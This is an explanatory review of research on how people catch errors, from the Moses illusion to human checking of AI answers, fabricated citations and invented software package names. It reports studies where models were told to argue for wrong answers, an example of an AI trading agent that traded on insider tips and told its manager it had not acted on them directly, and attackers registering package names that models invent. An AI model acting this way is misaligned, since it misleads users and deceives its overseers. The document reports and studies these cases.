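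Suppose, using invented numbers, that true claims have an average mismatch of 0, likely errors 0.5 and unlikely errors 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. A checker who wants strong grounds for doubt flags anything above 1.5. The checker will then flag a likely error only if its mismatch is more than one standard deviation above the average for such errors, which happens 16% of the time. An unlikely error can be up to half a standard deviation below its average and still be flagged.

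| Criterion | Likely errors caught | Unlikely errors caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 69% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 93% | 31% |

Lowering the criterion to 0.5 lets the checker catch half of the likely errors, but the checker also flags nearly a third of the true claims. In a report with 90 true claims, five likely errors and five unlikely ones, the checker would catch about three more errors and raise about 22 more false alarms. No choice of criterion closes the gap between likely and unlikely errors, because the gap depends on sensitivity. The checker's sense of mismatch has an AUROC, the measure used earlier for warning signs, of 0.64 for likely errors and 0.92 for unlikely ones.

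Kamas and colleagues applied this theory to the Moses illusion. They tried several ways of helping people notice wrong words and found that much of the apparent improvement was only greater suspicion. The table shows the results without and then with each kind of help. A false alarm here is a "can't say" or "distorted" response to a sound question.

| Help given | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
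| People only look for errors and need not answer the questions | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% |
| Key word in capitals, first experiment | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% |
| Key word in capitals, second experiment | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% |
| Preceding question about a feature that sets the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% |

When people did not have to answer the questions, their catch rate was 22 points higher, but their sensitivity (d′) was 1.62, compared with 1.70 when they had to answer. Putting the doubtful word in capitals produced a small gain on one measure of sensitivity but no reliable change in d′. Only the preceding question raised the catch rate without raising false alarms. Telling people to be vigilant or pointing at the doubtful word therefore mostly changes how much they flag.

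An experiment that mixes likely and random errors in one list can avoid this problem. If readers cannot tell in advance which kind of error they will meet, they apply the same criterion to both, and the false alarm rate is the same. A difference in catch rate then reflects a difference in sensitivity.

### When errors are rare

In most experiments on the Moses illusion, half of the questions are faulty. A document checked at work may contain only a few errors, and people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Bottoms and colleagues varied the proportion of faulty questions and found that people were better at catching them when they were more common. The effect is better known from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one.

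Signal detection theory suggests a reason. When nearly every claim is true, even a fairly strong sense of mismatch usually comes from a true but surprising claim, so a checker who wants to make few wrong judgments will raise the criterion. Take the invented numbers above, let half of the errors be likely and half unlikely, and suppose the checker wants as few wrong judgments as possible in total. If p is the share of claims that are false, the best criterion x satisfies

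½(e^(0.5x − 0.125) + e^(2x − 2)) = (1 − p)/p

The left side is how many times more common a mismatch of x is among false claims than true ones. The right side is the number of true claims per false claim, so x has to rise as p falls.

| Share of claims that are false | Best criterion | Likely errors caught | Unlikely errors caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 38% | 88% | 21% |
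| 10% | 2.36 | 3% | 36% | 1% |
| 2% | 3.27 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.05% |

As false claims become rarer, both catch rates fall, but the rate for likely errors falls by a much larger proportion. This checker catches unlikely errors about twice as often as likely ones when half of the claims are false, and about eleven times as often when one in ten is false. So the checker performs worse overall when errors are rare, and likely errors make up more of those that remain.

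Real checkers do not calculate a criterion, and many should not treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. If missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm and one claim in ten is false, the best criterion is 0.81, the same as when half the claims are false and both mistakes are equally bad. Someone checking a drug dose should accept many false alarms. But a person who has just read forty correct claims in a row may become less suspicious without deciding to.

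### From trick questions to checking a report

The error in the Moses question is in a part of the sentence that readers take for granted. The question is about the number of animals, and "two" is correct in the story. A false claim in a report is often the main point of its sentence, where people notice errors more easily. In a study by Brédart and Modolo that Büttner tabulates, people missed 9% of errors when the sentence emphasized the wrong word ("It was Moses who...") and 34% when it emphasized something else. When Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, a task closer to proofreading, participants caught 69 to 80% of it. The miss rate of about half in the classic experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how often people miss a false statement in a report.

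Other differences make checking a report harder. People in these experiments usually knew the right answer and were warned that some questions were faulty. Someone checking the birthplace of an obscure basketball player doesn't know the answer and can only judge whether the one given is typical of such players. A likely error may then seem less out of place than the truth.

In the invented prior, Chicago has a probability of 8% and 79 rare cities have 1% each. Suppose the players whose birthplaces the model knows come from these cities in the same proportions, and a report gives their true birthplaces but says "Chicago" for everyone else. A reader who flags every rare city would flag 79% of the true birthplaces and none of the errors. This reader's sensitivity to the false "Chicago" is below zero, so the average mismatch of 0.5 for likely errors in the signal detection example overstates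 how well the reader would detect them.

The kind of expectation also differs. Moses misleads people because he resembles Noah, the right answer. Chicago may have little in common with the player's real birthplace, but people accept it because many players come from there. Barton and Sanford's crash scenarios are closer to this kind of error, since people judged the same wrong word by what usually happens in each situation. But their experiments used a single puzzle, and every participant knew that survivors aren't buried.

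Finally, a checker can usually take more time and look things up, which the people in these experiments could not do. Time alone helps somewhat. When Beucler and colleagues let 100 people reconsider their hurried answers without a time limit, the share of faulty questions they caught rose from 20% to 36%. Whether people look something up depends partly on whether they feel any doubt, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In their hurried answers, people were 72% confident on average when they missed an error, compared with 90% when they correctly answered a sound question, so they had some sense that something was wrong. But in the experiment that compared close and distant substitutes, people who missed an error were about equally confident whether the wrong name was close, like Moses (74%), or distant, like Goliath (73%).

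## How well people catch AI errors

Recent experiments test people on false answers from language models instead of trick questions. Some use natural errors, which a model made when its task was to answer correctly. In others, researchers tell a model to defend a wrong answer, so people face a more forceful argument than most confabulations come with.

### Questions that a model got wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors by collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked for a fact, such as the name of a film director who fits several clues. Others asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an assistant's last message was deceptive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions. At least three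 people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

The results show how often people could have corrected the model from what they knew or could find out. They don't measure how often people would catch its errors, because these people never saw a model's answer, and a checker can doubt a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The table gives the outcomes per 1,000 questions.

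| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 |

The committees were right on 62.5% of all questions, close to Sonnet's 65.3%. But they were right on 76% of the questions Sonnet answered correctly and only 36.7% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong on 220 questions in 1,000, compared with the roughly 130 expected if the committees' errors were unrelated to Sonnet's.

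People and models therefore tend to fail on the same questions, though less so than two models do. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A person can give a better second opinion than a more accurate model. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall, but on seven of the eight datasets the committees correctly answered more of the questions Sonnet had missed.

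The overlap only weakly supports step two of the argument, that the model's prior resembles the checker's. People and models will both get a hard question wrong, even if they find different answers plausible. The correlation also doesn't account for which wrong answer each gave, and some datasets allow only two answers, so any two wrong answers to the same question must match.

On some questions the overlap nearly disappeared. When the household robot received a specific instruction, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. On 39 of the unsafe tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict in all five samples and the committee was right. Repeated sampling does not reveal such errors, but people could recognise them, presumably because they know from daily life what is dangerous in a kitchen. This matches the argument's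 prediction for errors that are likely under the model's prior and unlikely under the checker's.

The 36.7% figure comes from datasets that Shi and colleagues chose because both people and models make mistakes on them, so it is not an everyday rate. They rejected any dataset on which a test model scored 70% or more. Many of the errors are misjudgements rather than confabulations, and some are debatable. One dataset asks which of two chatbot replies a user preferred, but the raters could not see the earlier conversation that the user had in mind.

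### Help from a model

Shi and colleagues also gave other raters two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and raters could not see which one the model favoured. In the second, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
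|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (help: candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right (help: candidate answers) | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong (help: smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right (help: smaller questions) | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with smaller questions. But those averages don't show the harm the help did, because the number of questions per 1,000 on which the committee could correct Sonnet fell from 127 to about 71.

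Hiding the model's ranking did little to protect the raters. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deception and 16% of the time on the questions about chatbot replies. Both datasets have two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

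Raters may have chosen Sonnet's favourite because they found the same answer likely. But people without help got more of these questions right, so the reasons Sonnet gave for each candidate answer probably mattered too, and the wording of those reasons could reveal how Sonnet ranked the answers. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. Sonnet stated flatly that the denial was truthful, but introduced the correct reading, that it was deceptive, with "one could argue". All three raters without help spotted the deception, but two of the three with help missed it.

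When raters saw candidate answers, their accuracy fell most on questions that ask for specific facts, which are the closest in the collection to asking for an obscure player's birthplace. The drop was 26 points. For these questions, the candidate answers came from a version of Sonnet that could not search the web, while the version whose answers Shi and colleagues scored could. People working alone may also have searched, since the instructions did not clearly forbid it. One plausible explanation for the drop is that seeing three candidate answers stopped people from looking for another, but nobody recorded whether they searched.

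Gemini broke questions into smaller ones, which were meant to draw out what people knew but left them little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Breaking up a question could also create new errors. One question asked for a Danish director born 24 years after a singer and 60 years after a producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the raters did not see it. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

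Help was very useful where the models knew much more than the raters. On questions about when the law or medicine requires treating groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. But raters cannot easily tell whether a model knows more than they do or is wrong.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements on household tasks. Both kinds of help are also compared with the same unaided group, so anything unusual about that group would affect both results. However, a difference in ability would not easily explain the results, because less able raters should do worse on every kind of question. People with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they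 would if they deferred to it.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people talked with an assistant whose errors were deliberate. The researchers told GPT-4.5, and later GPT-5, to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

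In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants agreed with it by the end of the fifth conversation, for the groups whose adviser had always been right or always been wrong in the first four. "Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

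| Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right so far | Adviser always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had confidently answered correctly (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had confidently answered correctly (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

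Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the adviser. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback among 420 students. On the last question, the adviser argued for the wrong option on the item each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still changed 48% of these answers, compared with 38% for a reliable adviser. That difference could be due to chance, but the four wrong answers did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence when students weren't told about them.

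Much of this success came from the arguments. Other students in Experiment 3 saw only a statement that one option was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Among those who had the always-wrong adviser and got no feedback, 16% adopted the false answer. A chatbot usually argues less for a confabulated birthplace than GPT-4.5 did when instructed to, so the 48% is probably too high for people who are sure of a different answer, though people who ask a chatbot for a fact rarely are.

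### What feedback changes

Feedback cut agreement with the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. In signal detection terms, this could reflect a stricter criterion or better sensitivity. Experiment 3 cannot separate the two because the adviser never defended a true answer, so students had no chance to reject one by mistake.

Experiment 1 can separate them better, because the adviser defended the right answer in about half of the last conversations. People who had received feedback adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. They had learned from the feedback how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to recognise which of its claims were false.

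This limits how much feedback can help with confabulations. People can learn to reject the answers of a model that is always wrong, but when a chatbot is right 19 times in 20, they have to identify the one wrong answer. They also rarely get prompt, reliable corrections outside the laboratory. For example, a reader who accepts the wrong birthplace for a basketball player may never come across the right one.

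People's trust was high from the start. In a fourth experiment, with US adults recruited online, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. A record of correct advice raised this only to 90%, and the increase could be due to chance. Bad performance lowered their trust only when someone confirmed that it was bad.

### When the truth has an advantage

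If false claims are harder to defend, people should reject them more often than true ones, even without feedback. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues analysed 677 conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its past record gave no clue to whether it was right. The adviser persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one.

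This gap depended entirely on how confident people were in their original answer. The study's model estimates that a true answer was about one point more persuasive than a false one for someone 50% confident, and about 17 points more persuasive for someone 90% confident. The advantage grew because people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answers. The estimated chance of doing so fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%.

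However, confidence protected people only when they were right. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of these high-confidence answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so the wrong option was usually one that many people already found likely. The experiments therefore contain few errors that would seem strange to a checker, and cannot show whether people would have rejected strange errors more often.

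The advantage also disappeared when participants saw only the answer, which suggests that it comes from arguments breaking down under discussion. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it would be half its day 10 size. The correct answer is day 9. When told to argue for day 5, the model abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. Discussion is unlikely to help much with arbitrary facts such as a birthplace, because a false answer like "Chicago" leads to no contradiction that a reader could discover by asking more questions.

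In the fourth experiment, human advisers won agreement in 65% of all conversations, compared with 83% for GPT-5. In the last conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Having a true answer helped humans more than it helped GPT-5, though this difference could be due to chance. People defending a position often invented clumsy facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the humans' messages, which may explain part of its success.

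Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but were not clearly better at resisting the model's arguments. On the trick questions, by contrast, graduate students caught more errors in their own field. The comparison is uneven, because most of the participants who faced the model's arguments were undergraduates, and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly more, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire.

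### Invented details from films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the errors closest to the confabulations in the argument, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write such details down, so a model that learned mostly from text is likely to guess. StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash produced the errors without any instruction to deceive, but the researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong.

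Some participants could ask the model about each question, and others had no AI. Everyone could decline to answer. In all experiments after the first, people who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether participants wanted it or not.

| Without payment for accuracy | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
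| Declined to answer, second experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Declined to answer, last experiment (advice always shown) | 35% | 1% |
| Correct answers, last three experiments together | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence from 0 to 100, third experiment | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The row for correct answers matters most for error detection. The share of correct answers fell by two-thirds, from 27.5%, when people could see the model's answer. If the advice had affected only people who had no idea, they would have switched from declining to answering wrongly, and the share of correct answers would not have changed. Since random assignment made the groups comparable, the advice must have eliminated at least two in three of the correct answers people would have given alone. Many people therefore knew enough to reject the advice, or at least to make a better guess, and followed it anyway.

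Access to false advice raised average confidence here by 46 points, which means that people had little sense of having missed anything. By contrast, people who missed an error in a trick question were somewhat less confident. People who look things up only when they feel unsure will rarely check.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get facts right can reasonably follow one on an unfamiliar question, even though this policy fails on questions chosen to defeat it. The experiment shows what happens when people receive a confabulation, but not how much the same habit would hurt them in ordinary use. The researchers also did not test whether people defer as readily to an AI they know is usually right.

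Better models would have given participants fewer false answers, but the remaining ones would not necessarily have been easier to catch. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the easier questions correctly, but all three were wrong about the vehicle.

These experiments cannot compare likely errors with random ones, because they used only six questions and did not measure how likely each false answer seemed. Some answers do seem more likely than others, since a person who has never seen *Momo* would sooner guess a green turtle than a purple one. But the analysis counts all wrong answers alike, so it does not show whether people rejected the model's stranger answers more often.

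### Doubting an answer and accepting it anyway

People checking an AI's answer can fail to notice an error, or they can notice something wrong and let it pass. Those who see no problem need better information, but a reason to act may be enough for someone who already has doubts.

In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the last experiment, where the advice always appeared, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%.

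With payment, the share of attempted questions that people got right also doubled, from about 7% to about 15%, which greater caution alone would not explain. In the Moses illusion, by contrast, payment mainly made students say "don't know" more often. The paid participants may have looked up the answers, but then payment should also have helped people without AI, and in this experiment their accuracy stayed at 27%. More likely, some people already had a better answer in mind and rejected the model's answer only when money depended on it.

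Even then, most people did not overrule the AI. In the third experiment, paid participants with access to AI answered 17% of questions correctly, declined to answer 2% and got the rest wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI.

People also sometimes keep following an adviser whose answers they have doubted. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people who had learned that their adviser was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they had followed it in 61% of the last conversations. When participants received no feedback, they resisted false answers more often than true ones during the early conversations, in which they felt sure of their own views. In Experiment 3, they agreed with the adviser 48% of the time when its answer was false and 81% when it was true. By the last conversation, however,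 they followed an adviser whose claims they had often rejected as readily as one whose claims they had mostly accepted.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, an AI trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The dataset labels the message as not deceptive because it discloses the tips. Three people who judged the message without help agreed, with an average confidence of 67%. Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers and reasons, and all of them gave the model's answer, that the message was deceptive, with an average confidence of only 42%. Six people are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits people deferring to the model despite their doubts.

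### Never checking

Many errors get through because nobody tries to check them, and experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues recorded whether people looked elsewhere. These results show how people judge an answer once they are thinking about it, which is the best case for catching an error without outside help.

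In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, unpaid participants sought the model's advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Payment reduced this only to 4.9. People who consult a model on nearly every question, and whose confidence afterward is 76 out of 100, have little reason to check a second source.

A chatbot's manner may also affect whether people question its answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users set aside their usual suspicion of machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In Jones and colleagues' conversations, participants were more likely to agree with an adviser that flattered them in its first message, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random.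 But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that politeness made people less likely to accept a chatbot's false answers during a difficult quiz.

A conversational tone, like easy-to-read type, could make people less likely to catch every kind of error. It mainly affects whether they compare the claim with anything at all.

Liao and Sundar also found that offering users a way to verify the information made them more sceptical. Such tools could help where warnings and payment are not enough, if sceptical readers then open a source.

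## Fabricated citations and software packages

Invented citations and software package names are easier to check than invented birthplaces, because large catalogues cover nearly all published papers and packages, while nobody keeps a complete list of where people were born. Researchers can therefore measure how closely invented references and package names resemble real ones, and how often people fail to catch them.

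### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles.

The researchers checked only whether each title existed. A search of two combined scholarly databases matched 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed entries that did not cite academic work, and a second search used cleaned-up versions of the remaining titles. That left 1.54% without a match, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar.

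A title that still has no match may be real. The article may be in a small journal that the databases don't cover, or the software may have garbled the title. Such failures happened at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of titles had no match in 2022 and 0.9% have none now, they would estimate that 0.4% of current references are fabricated, without knowing which ones.

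By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which together is about 12,700 invented references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to December.

This method attributes the whole rise since 2022 to language models. As evidence for this, arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers. The estimate is probably too low because it misses references that attach invented authors to a real title. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title if several papers cite it, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can count as real.

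### Famous names in unusual combinations

Zhao and colleagues described the invented references without identifying them individually. They gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented, which in the example above would be 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. They then estimated how references' features change as this probability rises, compared with real references from the same month and field.

Some author names in the arXiv papers' invented references matched real researchers working on similar subjects. Those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This fits the earlier finding that wrong answers to some factual questions tend to be popular names.

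The comparison leaves out names that matched no researcher's profile, and names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match one than names in real references. The invented references also listed fewer authors. In many sciences the senior researcher's name comes last, and this tendency was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references. The models apparently learned which names are common in a field better than they learned how names are combined in author lists.

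These departures from real patterns do little to help a reader spot a fabricated citation. Many real papers have two authors, and many list a junior researcher last, so the differences show up only in averages over thousands of references. An unfamiliar name might make a specialist suspicious, but even specialists don't know everyone who publishes in their field.

Invented references can look ordinary. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 of them from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari found that 66 had no overlap with any real publication and 27 mixed real and invented details. One reference lists four authors and a 2023 signal-processing conference for "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras". No such paper exists, but the title uses the right vocabulary for its field.

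Other fabricated citations borrow more from real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a reference "chimeric" if it combines plausible details, some of them real, into a publication that does not exist. One example cites a real paper about a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Its arXiv identifier is correct, so a reader who follows the link will find a paper on the expected subject.

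### Deceived or not looking

Moderators and journals miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

These figures of 21% and 15% may include invented references that disappeared without anyone noticing they were fake, so the figures don't measure how many reviewers caught. Moderation at arXiv is not designed to check reference lists, but when a moderator rejects a manuscript for other faults, its invented references are removed too. An author who rewrites a section after peer review may also drop an invented reference that nobody doubted.

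Some of the NeurIPS references are strong evidence that nobody read them, even though three to five experts reviewed each paper. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a web address "to be updated", and any attentive reader would have seen that it was unfinished. Another credits John Smith and Jane Doe.

Ansari says reviewers missed the fabricated references because they combine several kinds of plausibility, such as a suitable title and a working link. That combination could have deceived a reviewer who checked quickly. But the 100 references include only fabrications that reviewers missed, so they cannot show whether reviewers caught cruder ones more often. The explanation also does not account for the entries with placeholder names.

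Researchers seem to know that AI models invent references, but they rarely look for them in other people's papers. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) received 94 usable survey responses from researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of those 30, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Among the respondents who used AI tools, 41% said they encountered invented references often or very often.

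Peer review may remove some fabricated citations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP language technology conferences. In the review rounds for two of the 2025 conferences, their software flagged references in 24 to 30% of the submissions that authors had made public, compared with 18 to 19% of accepted papers. However, most of the flags were false alarms, and reviewers may have rejected the papers for unrelated weaknesses.

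Invented references are also hard to find by chance. A typical paper at the ACL conferences lists 39 references, and most affected papers contain only one or two invented ones. If one of the 39 were invented, a reviewer who checked five at random would have a 13% chance of finding it.

Authors have a better chance of catching a bad reference because they choose what to cite. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. They may have known the literature less well and found the inventions harder to recognise, or they may have relied more on AI. Xu and colleagues found that 41.5% of authors copy reference entries without checking them, which suggests that carelessness also plays a large part.

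The survival figures therefore provide little evidence about step three of the argument, which concerns errors that a checker considers. An entry that nobody reads survives whether its listed author is a famous researcher or "Firstname Lastname". The figures do show that publication in a reviewed journal is weak evidence that every reference exists.

### When the detector is wrong

Software can look up every reference in a paper, but it makes mistakes. The table compares what three automatic searches flagged with what people later confirmed.

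| Search | Flagged by software | Confirmed as untraceable or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, ACL conferences | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences | 2,530 references | 603 references (24%) |
| İlter, first version | 939 references | None |

We should expect these low rates of confirmation when inventions are rare. Suppose that one reference in 1,000 is invented and that the software fails to find 0.5% of the real ones. Among 1,000 references, it will flag the invented one and about five real ones, so only one flag in six is correct.

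Sakai and colleagues found that several flags in one paper are much better evidence of fabrication than a single flag. They confirmed an invented reference in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% with four, and all ten with nine or more. Despite the false alarms, they found a clear rise in affected papers, from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed. Searches for these garbled identifiers failed, and the software counted the citations as fabricated. It also extracted no references from 16 of the papers.

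After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the authors' source files and withdrew the 17% claim. The new count, published in November, was 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 references flagged in January was invented, and nine of the 13 that were invented appeared in papers that the first version had failed to read. The new rate is lower than the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. However, two papers contained 11 of the 13, so another sample of 50 papers could easily give a different rate.

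Even with clean data, İlter's software was poor at identifying invented references that resembled real papers. It classed eight of the 13 inventions as partial matches, a category that also contained many real papers with slightly different titles. Comparing the authors' names helped with only two of the nine chimeric references, because the altered titles often no longer led to the real paper. A person had to read the entries to identify the inventions.

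The records that software relies on can be wrong too. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. The paper's hand-checked count of invented references at one conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools and found that they often gave useful warnings, but that incomplete databases and faulty extraction limited them.

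Asking a language model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 100 references, half of them valid. On average, the models flagged 46% of the invalid references and 70% of the valid ones as invalid, which is worse than guessing at random. The researchers had switched on web search through an outside service, but it may not have worked fully.

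### The same invented package, again and again

A software package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. Because anyone can register an unused name, an attacker could publish harmful software under a name that models often invent.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) provides baseline measurements of how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the package names against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

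The researchers tested whether these inventions were accidents of sampling by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and running each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Repeating a prompt would therefore expose many inventions, but it would make nearly half look like settled knowledge.

Invented references seem to recur less than invented package names. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests for references, real ones scored up to 0.58 on a measure of stability, depending on the model, while invented ones scored at most 0.23. A likely reason is that a paper's title can vary in many more ways than a short package name can.

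In the baseline study, 81% of the distinct invented names each appeared in only one model's output. This suggests that a second model would rarely make the same mistake, but the figure counts each name once, however often it was invented, which gives too much weight to rare inventions.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models two years earlier. The open model, DeepSeek, no longer did much worse than the others. Smaller open models still do. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), models from three open families invented between 18% and 48% of the packages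 they recommended.

Churilov found that any two models shared, on average, 22% of the invented names that either had produced, with pairs ranging from 17% to 34%. All five models invented the same 104 names. These were 4.6% of the 2,282 distinct inventions, but they accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model gave an invented name, or 42%. A programmer who encounters an invented package name therefore has a good chance of seeing one that all five models produce.

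Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which every model then learns. Models may also extend the same naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package, which would make them easy to misread as real. Some of these near matches must be due to chance, since PyPI alone has about 857,000 registered names.

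This study also needed a correction because earlier versions compared the names with outdated lists and counted some correct code as wrong, since a Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. Checking the live registries in November 2026 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the list of shared names from 127 to 104.

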